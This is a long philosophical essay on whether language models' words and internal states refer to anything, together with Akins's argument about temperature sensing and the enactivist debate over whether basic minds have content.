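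Ambiguous names remain a difficulty. A speaker who says "Paris" can intend the city in France or the one in Texas, but a model may intend neither. Grindrod mentions Eliot Michaelson's proposal that later parts of a conversation can help determine what a word referred to. That would settle the reference if the next sentence mentioned the Eiffel Tower, but not if the conversation ended at "Paris".

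Søgaard objects that inherited reference is too easy for a model to acquire. A model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would have the same links to a community of speakers as a capable model. Søgaard also describes two models that complete "Benny slams the" with "door". One relies on the connection between slamming and doors, and the other on an accidental connection between Benny and doors. Both were trained on the same text, so the history of the words alone gives us no reason to say that one understands "door" better. Grindrod's theories are stricter because they set conditions on what happens inside the model, which must have stored the right information or respond to what words are for.

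### Getting reference inside

Even if inherited reference explains why GPT2-Medium's output is about Warsaw, the Warsaw state at layer 19 that led to the output could still be about nothing. The state is not an English word, and no community has ever used it to refer to anything. Similarly, a printer's pages can refer to Warsaw even though nothing in the printer does.

One way to assign reference to a model's internal states is to work back from the output, so that a state is about whatever the word it produces is about. But a key that printed "Warsaw" when pressed would also produce a word that refers to the city, and it would be odd to say that the key represented Warsaw. The rule would also wrongly favour states that print words, and might give no content to states that work out which word to print. In the experiments of Zahedi and colleagues, for example, the direction that redirected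 an answer from one country to another was not the direction that made the model print the country's name.

Alternatively, the state could be a link in the chain. A name survives a change of format when someone writes down a spoken conversation or saves it on a disk, so perhaps it also survives conversion into a vector. This is plausible for the vector a model looks up when it reads the token "Warsaw". It is less plausible at layer 19, because the prompt mentioned only Poland and the model had to supply the capital. A defender could reply that training stored the name in the parameters and the prompt retrieved it, much as a question can bring a name to a person's mind. The defender would then have to show that what the model retrieves functions as the name and doesn't just make the name more likely.

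Evans's work suggests a third route, through mental files. A mental file is a body of information that a thinker keeps about one object, and it is about the object that the information came from, even if some of the information is wrong. Cappelen and Dever apply this idea to SmartCredit's information about Lucie, though they warn that talk of files is a metaphor. In a language model, the file would have to be in the parameters, because files last and an activation vector exists only while the model processes a particular text. The Warsaw state would be more like a temporary copy of some of the file's contents. An experimenter could test whether the model uses the same stored information to answer questions about Warsaw's river, its mayor and its status as a capital.

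Even after a successful test, we would have to choose whether the file's source is Warsaw or the people who wrote about it. Everything in the file came from those people, but much of what they wrote came, directly or indirectly, from the city. Evans would presumably choose the city, since our information about Aristotle also came through other people and we still refer to him. But his reason would be that naming practices work this way among speakers, and a sceptic doubts that part of a network takes part in such a practice.

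The defenders of inherited reference do not claim to have settled what internal states are about. Mandelkern and Linzen ask about a model's words. Cappelen and Dever begin with outputs and leave for later the internal states that never appear as outputs. They want a theory that eventually covers both, because Lucie, in their example, will want to know SmartCredit's reasons. Grindrod wants an account on which outputs are meaningful whether or not internal states have content.

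Grindrod's use of Evans makes that separation somewhat harder to maintain. To be a consumer of the name "Warsaw", a model must store information associated with the name. If storing this information means having states about Warsaw, the model needs internal content. If it means only having statistics that let it reproduce what people write, the separation holds, but then the rich information that seemed to distinguish the model from a parrot may be entirely about text. Grindrod replies that these statistics can reflect facts about meaning, because meaning affects where words occur. That is true, but it shows only that the states carry information about meaning, which is not enough for them to have content.

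### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked when it is useful to describe something as having beliefs, and he set out his answer most fully in *The Intentional Stance* (1987).

Suppose someone wants to predict a chess computer's next move. They could calculate what every transistor will do, which Dennett called taking the physical stance. They could take the design stance and rely on knowledge of how the program is supposed to work. Or they could take the intentional stance, which means treating the computer as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe about the position and what it ought to want, and predicting that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires. Against a good program, only the intentional stance is practical.

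Dennett's distinctive claim is that having beliefs is just being reliably predictable in this way. He did not think this made beliefs imaginary. In *Real Patterns* (1991) he argued that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data shorter than a complete list, even if it gets some details wrong. The chess computer's behaviour contains such a pattern whether or not anyone notices it.

Beliefs in this sense need not correspond to particular internal states. Dennett discussed a chess program that a programmer described as thinking it should get its queen out early. The description was accurate and useful for beating the program, but no part of the program contained that rule. The tendency emerged from many other rules.

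In the Warsaw case, the stance therefore applies first to the whole model. One interpreter might say that the model wants to answer truthfully and believes that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. Another might say that it wants to continue the text plausibly and believes that "Warsaw" comes next. After the prompt "The capital of Poland is", both descriptions lead us to expect "Warsaw". For a model that merely continues texts, only the second leads us to expect "Gdańsk" after the opening of the spy novel in which the government has fled there. For a chatbot that gives the same correct answer however people phrase the question, and corrects users who get it wrong, the first description may let us predict more with less effort. If two descriptions predicted equally well everywhere, Dennett would say that no deeper fact made one of them right.

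On this view, the layer 19 state has content only if treating it as a contributor to the model's beliefs improves the predictions. It might, but a belief about Warsaw could instead be spread across the network, as the chess program's preference for its queen was.

### Content as a gloss

In *How to Think about Mental Content* (2014), Frances Egan separates a computational theory of an ability from the content that scientists attribute to the internal states involved.

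One of her examples is reaching for an object. A theory of this ability might say that the brain subtracts one vector from another:

*D* = *T* − *H*

To explain reaching, scientists say that *T* represents where the target is, *H* where the hand is, and *D* the movement needed to bring the two together. Egan thinks the computational theory proper doesn't include these claims. The theory specifies the mathematical function, how the brain computes it, and the facts about normal surroundings that make computing it useful. In her view, the states have mathematical content essentially, since subtraction needs vectors to subtract. But claims about hands and targets belong to what she calls a gloss, which connects the theory to the ability scientists set out to explain. Without the gloss, someone who knew only that the brain subtracts vectors would not see how a person picks up a cup.

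A gloss has to fit what the states correlate with and what the system does, but several glosses usually fit, and the choice among them depends on the scientist's purposes. Shea's theory bases content on whichever correlation most directly explains success. Egan made the same complaint about this theory in a 2020 comment, which Søgaard summarises, arguing that judging which correlation explains success most directly involves pragmatic considerations such as simplicity.

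In the theory proper, the perceptron at layer 19 adds a certain vector, after which the model's output step gives "Warsaw" the highest score. A researcher studying how the model answers geography questions can gloss this as retrieving Poland's capital, while one studying text prediction can gloss it as making a certain token more likely. On Egan's view, both glosses can be appropriate, and neither researcher has discovered what the state is really about.

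Interpreters can choose a description that suits their purposes, but only from those that fit the state's behaviour. For example, "truth" is a poor description of a state that follows popular opinion, even if the interpreter wants a lie detector.

It also matters whose purposes count. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, gives the example of someone trying to navigate Brussels with a map of Lisbon. This person is obviously misusing a map of Lisbon, but if each user's intentions decided what a map represented, it would be a bad map of Brussels. Ruyant instead appeals to norms of appropriate use, which makers or an established practice can set, and concludes that a language model as a whole represents a class of appropriate texts. Such norms could also constrain glosses on internal states, but researchers have no settled practice for states like the one at layer 19.

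### Whether such content explains anything

A natural objection to both Dennett and Egan is that content of this kind has no effects. The numbers in the layer 19 vector affect later layers, but if an interpreter switches from saying the vector is about Warsaw to saying it is about a token, the model's answers stay the same. So the content seems to add nothing to an explanation that was already complete.

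Dennett replies by comparing beliefs to centres of gravity. A chair tips over when its centre of gravity is no longer above its base. This explains why chairs of many different shapes tip when they do, even though the centre of gravity is not an extra part of the chair and adds no force to those acting on its parts. A description of every atom would explain each fall separately but leave out what the falls have in common. Similarly, content could explain what different prompts about Poland's capital have in common without being a further cause of the answer.

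This reply is good but limited, and it gives a way to check attributions of content. If layer 19 turns a country into its capital, the same addition should work for other countries. In Merullo and colleagues' experiments it worked only some of the time, so the description is partly right but far from complete.

In reply, Egan agrees that the gloss is not part of the causal explanation, and claims only that it shows how the computation answers the question scientists began with. On her account, the mathematics and the facts about the environment mostly explain why a system succeeds, so content may explain less than most theorists assumed.

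A sceptic might suggest dropping content altogether and treating a model's outputs simply as evidence, like a thermometer reading. Cappelen and Dever consider this for a network that detects stop signs, and reply that people need to know which property the network detects in order to rely on it. Small changes to an image, such as a few bits of coloured tape on the sign, can make such networks fail, which suggests that they respond to some complicated property of images that usually occurs with stop signs. Cappelen and Dever suspect that a full theory of when to trust such a detector would be close to a theory of content. But the sceptic may need to know only what the detector responds to and when that property occurs with stop signs.

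### Which views fit together

Søgaard sorts the debate about language models with four yes-or-no questions. Does a model grasp relations among words, such as that every car is a vehicle? Do its words refer because its internal structure matches the world? Do they refer because of external causes, such as links to a community of speakers? Or is reference of this external kind only for chatbots, which have learned from human feedback? Søgaard finds five positions in the literature and adds a sixth:

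| Position | Relations among words | Reference from internal structure | Reference from external causes | External reference for chatbots only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | no |
| 2 | yes | no | no | no |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 5 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 6 (Søgaard) | yes | yes | yes | no |

The four questions allow 12 combinations of answers, since the last two answers cannot both be yes, and the table lists six of them. Cappelen and Dever hold the fourth position, as do Mandelkern and Linzen. Søgaard prefers the sixth, on which internal structure naturally determines the content of words like "red" and chains of use determine the content of names.

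Søgaard puts Coelho Mollo and Millière in the fifth position, although they allow that pre-training alone can produce some content about the world. He calls the fifth position inconsistent because it implies that two models with identical parameters could differ in whether they refer. That is inconsistent only if parameters alone determine reference, which supporters of the position deny. The fourth position has a similar implication, since an accidental duplicate of a chatbot would have no links to a community of speakers.

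The table also combines two questions that Grindrod separates, whether a model's words have content and whether its internal states do, because Søgaard counts a model as having semantics if either does. Grindrod takes the fourth position on words but doubts that a pre-trained model's states refer to anything. Someone else could accept the fourth position for words and the third for states. Dennett and Egan have no row because neither holds that internal structure or external causes alone determine content, but their views are compatible with inherited reference. A person could hold that "Kraków" in a model's answer refers to Kraków because speakers use it that way, and that the state behind the answer has only a gloss. The answer that Kraków is the capital of Poland would then be false, even if nothing determined whether the state behind it had misrepresented Poland or correctly represented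 what people write.

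## Akins: senses that do not report the world

Philosophers who want to explain content scientifically usually start with the senses. A feeling of cold seems to be a simple case of a state that is about something, and if science can explain that, it might go on to explain thoughts about Warsaw. Kathleen Akins (1996) argued in *Of Sensory Systems and the 'Aboutness' of Mental States* that this is the wrong place to start, because many sensory signals may not be about anything in the ordinary sense. Her main example was the sense of temperature. *The Philosophy of Temperature Perception* (van Westen, 2023), a thesis that Akins helped to examine, sets out her argument and defends a more careful version of the view she attacked.

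### The traditional view

Akins called her target the traditional view of the senses. As van Westen reports it, the view makes three demands on a sensory signal:

- constant correlation: the signal is "produced when and only when a particular stimulus (or stimulus set) is present";
- preserved structure: relations among signals mirror relations among the things outside, so that hotter things always produce signals further along the same scale;
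- servility: the sense passes on what it registers without exaggerating or omitting anything, and leaves it to the rest of the brain to decide what matters.

A household thermometer meets these demands well. According to *What is Represented in the Brain?*, a set of UCSD lecture slides on Akins's paper, the senses are expected to meet them too because the brain has no other access to the world. If the senses were not mostly accurate, the brain could never find out what is there. Dretske's early theory includes a strict version of the first demand, that a signal must make the condition it signals certain.

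### How skin responds to temperature

Four kinds of nerve fibre in human skin respond to temperature. Two respond to painful heat or cold, and the other two, the warm fibres and the cold fibres, respond to temperatures in between. In Van Westen's figures for skin at a steady temperature, cold fibres fire most often between 20°C and 30°C and hardly fire below 17°C or above 40°C. Warm fibres become active at about 30°C, fire most often at about 40–43°C, and nearly stop above 50°C.

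Both curves rise and then fall, so the same firing rate can occur at two temperatures. If a cold fibre fires equally often at 20°C and at 30°C, its firing rate doesn't distinguish the two. The signal also doesn't preserve structure, because the rate rises and then falls as the skin warms.

A fibre's firing rate also depends on how the skin's temperature is changing. When the skin cools, cold fibres fire in a burst and then settle to their steady rate, and when it warms, they go quiet for a while. Warm fibres do the opposite. A cold fibre therefore fires faster when the skin has just cooled to 27°C than when the skin has been at 27°C for ten minutes.

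The fibres are also unevenly spread over the body. *Closing the Representational Gap* (Parchment 2016), an undergraduate essay that summarises this part of Akins's paper, reports that the nose has eight cold receptors for every warm one and that the lips have almost only cold ones. As a result, when someone wades into a cold lake, the same drop in temperature is bearable on the soles of the feet and shocking on the stomach.

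Akins argued that combining the warm and cold signals would not be enough for the brain to work out the temperature, because the result would also depend on how many fibres of each kind a patch of skin contains. Suppose that at some temperature each cold fibre fires 5 times a second and each warm fibre fires 10 times. Each second, a patch with eight cold fibres and one warm fibre produces 40 cold impulses and 10 warm ones, while a patch with two of each produces 10 cold impulses and 20 warm ones. The cold signal is stronger in the first patch and the warm signal is stronger in the second, although both are at the same temperature. To correct for this, the brain would need to know the mix of fibres in every patch, and Akins doubted that it does.

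John Locke described the most famous result in 1690. A person keeps one hand in warm water and the other in cold water for several minutes, then puts both into the same bowl of tepid water. In van Westen's version, the bowls are at 40°C, 10°C and 27°C. The tepid water feels cool to the hand from the warm bowl and warm to the hand from the cold bowl. Van Westen attributes this to the bursts, since one hand has just cooled and the other has just warmed.

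Tritsch (1990) found that this well-known illusion occurs only within a limited range of temperatures. The range was narrower when people gripped solid probes, and the illusion was weaker still when they used only their fingertips. Egeth (1970) found the opposite effect for some temperatures and waiting times, with the hand that had been warmer beforehand also feeling more warmth afterwards. People also judge moderate temperatures fairly well in everyday life, so the fibres' response curves are better evidence for Akins than the illusion is.

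### What the signals are for

The skin measures temperature badly, but Akins thought its function was to serve the body's needs, such as the need for a warning before heat or cold does damage. In a passage that the UCSD slides quote, she described the whole system as "one solution to man's various thermal needs". A rapid drop in skin temperature may call for action whatever the starting temperature, which would explain the burst. Filingeri similarly writes, in *Neurophysiology of skin thermal sensations*, that the behaviour that keeps body temperature stable depends on detecting changes in skin temperature and wetness.

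Akins called such a system narcissistic. A narcissist cares about events only as they affect himself, and similarly, signals from the skin depend on how a temperature affects the body as well as on the temperature itself. Parchment paraphrases the signal from the fibres in the head as closer to "it is too cold up here" than to "it is this cold up here".

Exact readings would not necessarily serve an animal better. According to the UCSD slides, it would still have to work out what to do about them. A bacterium looking for food needs to know whether it is moving up or down a chemical gradient, but not the actual concentration. Akins therefore wanted researchers to ask what a sense is doing instead of what it is detecting.

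Some later physiology fits her account. Shivering, sweating and the body's other responses to heat and cold seem to have their own circuits, each triggered by its own combination of skin and core temperatures. Van Westen reports that physiologists' older model is probably wrong. In that model, a region at the base of the brain works like a thermostat, combining signals from the skin and from deep in the body into one reading and comparing it with a set point. If each response does have its own circuit, the body can regulate its temperature without any state that stands for its temperature as a whole.

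### From nerve fibres to aboutness

To challenge theories of content, Akins's argument needs both the fact that skin is a poor thermometer and a premise about how those theories work. They are meant to explain aboutness through some natural relation, such as causing or carrying information, and they treat perception as the basic case that will later help to explain thought. This works only if sensory signals stand in the right relation to properties of the world. Akins argued that the signals in temperature sensing don't, so a theory that starts with them has no aboutness to build on.

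Akins saw little evidence that every sense has the means to decode its own responses. A defender of the traditional view might say that later stages of the brain extract the true temperature from the distorted signals, but she called this "little more than an expression of one's faith in the traditional view".

She also doubted that there is always a fixed property to decode. Muscle spindles respond to stretching, but the nervous system adjusts their sensitivity during a movement. One reply, in the UCSD slides, is that a detector with adjustable sensitivity is still a detector, provided that whatever uses its signals takes the adjustment into account. That seems right, but it again requires the rest of the system to have information that Akins thought it might lack.

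Akins did not deny that nerves carry information or that people can think about temperature. She wanted to know how a belief such as "it is over 70°F outside" comes to be about temperature. Parchment explains that she separated the "sensory-motor project" of guiding movement from the "ontological project", the ability to "impose stability, order, and uniformity upon a conception of the world". She thought that explaining how the senses guide movement does not explain how anyone comes to have such a conception, and she left that question open.

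Akins's wording varied even about the senses. According to the UCSD slides, she wrote in one place that simple actions require "diverse representational schemes" and in another that sensory systems are "nonrepresentational". The most cautious reading is that many sensory signals are not about properties of the outside world, and may not be about anything. Daniel Hutto, Erik Myin and Glenda Satne defend the stronger claim that basic minds have no content.

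Akins's generalisation from temperature to many other senses is open to question. For example, neighbouring points in the visual field activate neighbouring neurons in the primary visual cortex, so vision preserves at least some spatial structure. Parchment extends the argument to vision by citing experiments in which distances seemed longer to people carrying heavy loads. Even if that effect is real, the distance people judge while carrying a heavy bag can still increase with the actual distance.

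### Elder's reply

The philosopher Crawford Elder replied in 1998 that Akins had overlooked what Ruth Millikan's theory could offer the traditional view. In Millikan's theory, the main function of a sense is to start and guide behaviour, and detecting things is at most secondary. Conditions in the outside world matter because the behaviour succeeds only when they hold. A follower of Millikan therefore already asks what a sense is doing, and uses the answer to work out what its signals are about.

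This is a strong reply to the claim that a narcissistic signal cannot have content. A beaver's tail slap can be about danger even if it is often a false alarm, and the same could be true of the signals from cold fibres. If their burst narrows blood vessels in the skin, and this helped our ancestors when their skin was losing heat quickly, then the burst can mean that the skin is losing heat quickly.

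Elder also thought Akins had missed a probable difference between the temperature sense and distance senses such as vision and smell. A visual signal can steer an animal towards something on the other side of a field, whereas a cold signal often matters because of what is happening to the skin. If this difference is real, findings about the temperature sense are a poor guide to what visual signals are about.

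However, this reply works only if Millikan's theory does. As with the kimu, whose taste for red saved them from predators, it is hard to say which of the conditions that made a response succeed belongs in the content. Narrowing the blood vessels helped because the skin was cooling, but also because the body was at risk of getting too cold.

### Contents that involve the body

Van Westen argues that the temperature system does represent the temperature of the whole body, of a part such as a cold foot, or of an object that someone touches. He adopts Shea's account, which ties a signal's content to the job the system does. The temperature system's main job is to keep the core of the body at about 36.5–37.5°C, so its signals need to correlate with temperature only closely enough to do that. Van Westen thinks Akins demanded far too close a correlation.

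He also has an answer to the problem of ambiguous firing rates. Paricio-Montesinos and colleagues (2020) studied mice that could detect a warming of 1°C on their front paws. Warming made one group of fibres fire and silenced another. Mice without a molecule that responds to cool temperatures lacked the second group and could not detect warmth. This suggests that a mouse's brain distinguishes warm from cool by the pattern across the two groups, without needing information about how many fibres of each kind a patch of skin contains. The study is good evidence against one of Akins's objections, but it doesn't explain how an animal could tell *how* warm something is.

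Van Westen treats the bursts as an early warning, and says the system is "reporting anticipated temperatures". He gives a similar explanation of why steel feels colder than wood at the same temperature. Steel draws heat from the skin faster, so the skin may soon be too cold. Richard Gray proposed instead that the signals represent the rate at which heat passes between the skin and its surroundings. On his view, steel feels different from wood because heat really does leave the skin faster when it touches steel. Van Westen concedes that Gray can also explain more easily why a larger warm object feels hotter than a smaller one at the same temperature.

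Other accounts include the animal's interests in the content. The evaluativist theory of pain holds that a pain represents a disturbance in the body as bad for the person who has it, and van Westen extends this to milder feelings of heat and cold. Bence Nanay holds that to pick something up, a person needs to represent its weight relative to their own strength, not in kilograms. These representations are narcissistic, but they still have content and can be wrong, as when someone misjudges whether a box is too heavy for them.

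The two hands in the tepid bowl show how much depends on the choice:

| What the signals are about | Are the two hands' signals correct? |
|---|---|
| How warm the water is | Not both, because it is the same water |
| Whether the skin is cooling or warming | Both correct |
| Whether heat is leaving or entering the skin | Both correct |
| Whether harmful cold or heat is on its way | Both wrong, because water at 27°C will not soon harm either hand |

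The physiology is compatible with every row. If the signals are about relational properties instead of outside ones, they can still have content, but the same problem arises as with the frog, whose state could be about flies, food or small dark things.

Some cold fibres also fire at painfully high temperatures, so a very hot object can feel cold. This looks like an error on any of these proposals, because the object is hot, the skin is warming, heat is entering the skin, and the danger is not from cold. Van Westen admits that he can't explain this as a useful feature of the system, and he doesn't think narcissism explains it either, so he counts it as misrepresentation. Akins could call it a malfunction, in which a fibre fires when firing does no good, without adding that the fibre misrepresents anything.

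Van Westen concludes that his disagreement with Akins is mostly about words. She would probably accept that the signals carry information and that this information helps explain what the system does, so they disagree about whether to call it representation. This is fair about the signals themselves. But Akins also wanted to know whether sensory content could be the starting point for explaining thoughts about the world, and a signal that means "too cold for this hand" is a much less promising start than one that means "27°C".

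A similar mismatch could occur in artificial networks if some of their contents are "alien" in the way that Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest. A researcher looking for familiar concepts in such a network would be like someone who labels a cold fibre "temperature". The label would allow fairly good predictions over part of the fibre's range but would not explain the burst. Coelho Mollo and Millière still assume that such states, if they have content, are about something, however strange. Akins's doubt goes further, since a state could be useful to a system without being about anything.

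### From cold hands to thoughts about temperature

In *Narcissistic Sensations and Intentional Directedness*, Shani (2005) accepted most of what Akins said about the senses but rejected the gap she left between sensation and thought. He argued that all content is at root narcissistic and directed at action, even representations of objects and events that seem objective. Parchment reaches a similar conclusion, partly by arguing that concepts depend on the senses and so must share their narcissism.

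Parchment's inference is weak because thinking can correct for the biases of its sources. The history of temperature is an example. Water freezes and boils at stable temperatures, and the UCSD slides describe how people built measuring scales around such facts. Then they tried to work out what their instruments were measuring. A person's thought that the bath is at 40°C may therefore owe its content more to thermometers and the people who developed them than to any signal from the skin. This supports Akins's claim that the content of the thought does not come from the sensation. But at least one sense must still track something outside the body well enough for someone to read the thermometer.

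The skin's own signals are also useful for objective comparison, since people can usually tell by touch which of two objects is warmer, if the difference is large enough and neither is extremely hot or cold. Van Westen infers that the nervous system must preserve the order of temperatures somewhere. This is a good reason to think the brain does some of the decoding that Akins doubted, even if nobody knows exactly how.

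However, the signals that allow such comparisons may not be the ones that guide behaviour. Yahiro and colleagues (2017) damaged rats' thalamus, which is part of the pathway for telling warm from cool, and put the rats on plates at different temperatures. The rats still avoided the hot and cold plates and settled on the comfortable ones. Van Westen doubts that the result carries over neatly to people, who also do things like buying ice in the morning for an evening drink. If it does carry over even in part, the same receptors supply two pathways, and evidence that one represents temperature would not show that the other does.

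## Hutto, Myin and Satne: directedness without content

Akins left open how animals whose senses do not report the world could come to have thoughts about it. The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin answer that most of what minds do involves no content, and that content appeared only when people began to share practices such as making claims in a language. They set out the first part of this answer in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013). Enactivists explain minds through an organism's continuous interaction with its surroundings, and Hutto and Myin thought other enactivists' explanations still relied too much on content.

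One of their examples is the cricket, which Neumann (2023) describes in *The Hard Problem of Content and Why We Should Solve It*. A female cricket finds a mate by moving towards the male's song. Her auditory system is matched to the tone and rhythm of her own species' song, so she needs no inner map of the field. Neumann adds Herbert, a robot from Rodney Brooks's research that took empty soda cans from offices without any inner model of them. She accepts that such behaviour needs no content but thinks people are different. Someone who saw a rabbit eating dandelions on the lawn may later recognise it indoors and offer it a dandelion, which seems to require representing it as the same rabbit. Hutto and Myin could reply that the first meeting changed how the person is ready to respond to the rabbit, and ask what content would add.

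### The hard problem of content

Hutto and Myin's main argument concerns where content could come from. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A state has content only if it has conditions of truth or accuracy, so that it represents the world as being some way and the world might not be that way.
2. The only information in nature, apart from what people say and write, is covariance, in which one condition varies reliably with another.
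3. Covariance has no conditions of truth or accuracy.
4. So basic minds, which work without language, cannot get content by picking up information from their surroundings.

The third premise is easy to accept, because smoke and tree rings can mislead people but cannot be false. Miłkowski, who rejects the argument as a whole, gives another reason to distinguish covariance from content in *The Hard Problem of Content* (2015). If smoke varies with fire, then fire varies with smoke, but a picture can represent a fire without the fire representing the picture.

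Hutto and Myin call the difficulty of explaining content in natural terms the hard problem of content. They require explanations to appeal only to things that are "wholly nonmagical", a rule they name the Muggle constraint after the non-magical people in Harry Potter. According to Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, this leaves a choice between giving up on natural explanation and accepting, as Hutto and Myin do, that basic minds have no content.

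The numbered argument is only about information, but theories of content can also appeal to structural correspondence or biological function. In *Evolving Enactivism*, Hutto and Myin briefly dismiss structural correspondences, which are common in nature and no more true or false than tree rings. Biological function is a much stronger candidate for explaining content, because a part with a function can fail to perform it.

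### What selection supplies

Hutto and Myin agree that evolution geared the frog's state *R* to flies and that something goes wrong when the frog snaps at a pellet, but they deny that the failure is a false representation. In a passage that Mann and Pain quote, Hutto and Myin grant that certain external things reliably cause such states, that the states tend to produce certain effects, and that selection kept them for both reasons. All of this could be true of a state whose only job is to guide a response, not to represent that "things stand thus and so". Such a state can fail at its job without being false, just as a key can fail to open the lock it was cut for.

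Hutto, Myin and Satne use the term "ur-intentionality" for contentless directedness, which means being geared to things without representing them as being any particular way. Their theory of it, teleosemiotics, keeps the part of teleosemantics that explains why an animal responds to flies but drops the claim that the response involves content.

They stop there partly because selection already explains why the frog snaps at flies, so content would add nothing to the explanation. They also argue that content needs a standard for getting things right, while a function sets only a standard for doing well. They find the standard that content needs among language users, who in Huw Price's words bind themselves "to standards beyond themselves". Slors (2015), in *Two Improvements to the Intentional Stance Theory*, illustrates the difference with food. An animal can feed itself successfully, but it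 doesn't class what it eats as food, because it has no concepts of other categories to contrast with food.

The remaining reason is that selection does not depend on how we describe things. It favoured the same frogs whether we call what they caught flies, food or small dark things, but representing something as food is different from representing it as small and dark. Hutto and Myin conclude that a history of selection can explain which objects a state is directed at, but not how the state represents them.

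### Does function already allow for falsehood?

Miłkowski thinks others solved the hard problem decades ago. He attacks the second premise by listing kinds of information other than covariance. One is structural similarity, which lets a system reason about things it isn't sensing. Another is control information, the difference a signal makes to what its receiver is ready to do. For example, a lamp that goes out when the stereo does has only two states, but it can affect many of its owner's choices.

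This objection is weaker than it seems, because Miłkowski agrees that none of these kinds of information amounts to content. They are all relations, which hold only between things that exist, whereas people can represent things that don't exist. His stronger objection is that Dretske and Millikan never claimed that information was enough for content. They added functions, which allow a state to be false, as when damage to the visual system makes someone see figures that aren't there.

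Hutto and Myin can answer that they already accept functions and failures but deny that a failure of this kind is a falsehood. Miłkowski's example does not by itself show that they are wrong.

Mann and Pain address that denial directly. They think Hutto and Myin conflate two requirements for content. A state with content must be able to be true or false, and it must represent its object in one way rather than another, for example as food rather than as a small dark thing. Philosophers call the second property intensionality.

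On truth, Mann and Pain argue that Millikan's theory does more than add a function to a correlation. Honey bees that dance and the bees that watch them evolved together. The watchers' response determines which location a dance is supposed to correspond to, and the dance is true if there is food or a nest site there. That correspondence is a product of the system's design, unlike the correlation between tree rings and age. A dance could be true or false even if dances were often wrong.

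They also point out that a signal can be right by accident. Suppose a spasm in the frog's visual system produces *R* just as a fly passes. The system has malfunctioned, but *R* matches the situation and the frog eats. If a shadow triggers *R* in a healthy frog, the frog goes hungry because *R* doesn't match the situation, even though its visual system worked normally. So even in a frog, whether a signal matches the situation is separate from whether the system is working properly. This is the best argument against Hutto and Myin, because it provides a biological standard beyond proper functioning.

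A possible defence comes from the philosopher John Haugeland, who doubted that biology could make sense of a whole species being wrong. He imagined birds that use a yellow-detector to avoid poisonous butterflies, most of which are yellow. An unusual pattern of red and green stripes also triggers the detector, so the birds avoid edible striped butterflies too. Haugeland denied that the birds mistake the stripes for yellow, because every normal bird responds this way. On his view, an animal can be objectively wrong about objects only if it is committed to how they ought to behave. People show this commitment when they check a colour by other means, such as an instrument or a chemical test.

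Mann and Pain reply that this commitment might rest on functions that come from learning or cultural evolution, and that Haugeland did not rule this out. Millikan's theory also suggests a more direct answer. Avoiding a butterfly helped the birds' ancestors when the butterfly was poisonous, so the detector's signal could mean *poisonous* instead of *yellow*, in which case every bird in the species is wrong about the striped butterflies.

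Mann and Pain reject the intensionality requirement. In their example, Fred reads that Mark Twain has died and is only mildly interested. Later he hears that Sam Clemens, his well-loved neighbour, has died, and he is upset. He does not know that they were the same man. The usual explanation is that Fred's two beliefs represent one man in two ways. Millikan instead says that Fred has two internal structures that refer to the same man but have different effects, because he connects one with the books and the other with his neighbour. If her explanation works, a theory of content does not need different ways of representing the same thing.

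This part of the dispute matters less for language models than it might seem. A model's internal state might be directed at a word, a common belief or a city, and these are different things rather than one thing under three descriptions. A theory could therefore distinguish between them without explaining intensionality, and even a theory of directedness without content has to specify which of them the state is directed at.

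Once intensionality is set aside, it is hard to see what the two sides disagree about in the frog's case. They accept the same history, mechanism and failures, and Mann and Pain worry that the only remaining question is whether to use the word "true". *Demystifying Davidson* (Hutto and Satne 2018) begins with Donald Davidson's 1991 remark about animals' beliefs that "one can use words as one pleases". Davidson added that anyone who wants to talk about thought before language must explain precisely what they mean.

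### Ramsey's demand

Asking what we explain by calling a state a representation is one way to make the question more than verbal. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey argued that anyone who calls a state a representation must show how it serves as one in the system, not just what causes it and what it causes. He called this the job description challenge.

Mann and Pain describe car headlights that turn on when a sensor detects that the light has dropped below a certain level. The sensor's state varies with the light, and the designers intended it to. But describing the sensor as "a switch that closes in the dark" explains the headlights just as well as calling it "a representation of darkness". On Ramsey's view, a state that only passes on an effect in this way does not qualify as a representation. A map is different because someone can use it in place of the territory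 to plan a route. A rat's place cells seem to be used in the same way when their activity runs through possible routes and the rat then takes the shortest.

The demand therefore supports Hutto and Myin about the frog and counts against them about the rat. It also distinguishes similar-sounding claims about networks. If the Warsaw state at layer 19 only raises the score of one word, it is like the sensor. The circle of months is a better candidate, because models appear to use its shape to answer questions about the calendar. But showing that something does a representation's job does not settle what it represents.

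### The baseball analogy

Hutto and Myin accept that people have contentful thoughts, so they need an account of where the content comes from. Hutto developed one with Glenda Satne. In *The natural origins of content*, Hutto and Satne (2015) argue that philosophers should explain how content arose instead of trying to reduce it to something else, and should stop assuming that all intentionality, or directedness at things, involves content.

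They build on a 1990 survey in which Haugeland compared theories of intentionality to players on the bases of a baseball field. He sorted them into three traditions. Hutto and Satne think that each tradition fails alone, but that together they could make a team:

| Tradition | Where it looks for content | What it lacks | Its part in the new programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neo-Cartesian, such as Fodor, Dretske and Millikan | States inside the head | A step from responding successfully to being true | Explaining contentless directedness |
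| Neo-behaviourist, such as Dennett | Interpretations of behaviour | An account of how interpreters acquired concepts like belief, and a reason to think content is not just in the eye of the beholder | Explaining what it is for a person to have beliefs |
| Neo-pragmatist, such as Haugeland himself | Shared social practices | An account of how anyone could join a practice without already having contentful thoughts | Explaining how people acquired concepts like belief |

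The neo-pragmatist's difficulty is the most threatening, because it looks circular. Satne (2016) explains it in *A Two-Step Theory of the Evolution of Human Thinking*. Neo-pragmatists say that content comes from social practices. But taking part in a practice requires intelligence, which requires intentionality, which seems to require content. People would therefore need content before they could acquire it. Hutto and Satne break the circle by denying that intentionality requires content. They hold that the first people to join a practice needed only contentless directedness.

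In outline, evolution and learning shape an animal to respond to certain things. Animals that live in groups can also shape each other's responses. A parent might get an infant to look where someone is pointing, which requires the infant to be directed at things but not to think anything true or false about them. Over generations, such shaping could have led to practices that use words and other public symbols. In some of these, which Hutto and Satne call truth-telling practices, a claim is correct or incorrect "according to how things are anyway". A child who calls a fox a dog may at first correct herself because adults object. She has mastered the practice when she would correct herself because the animal is a fox, even if nobody objected.

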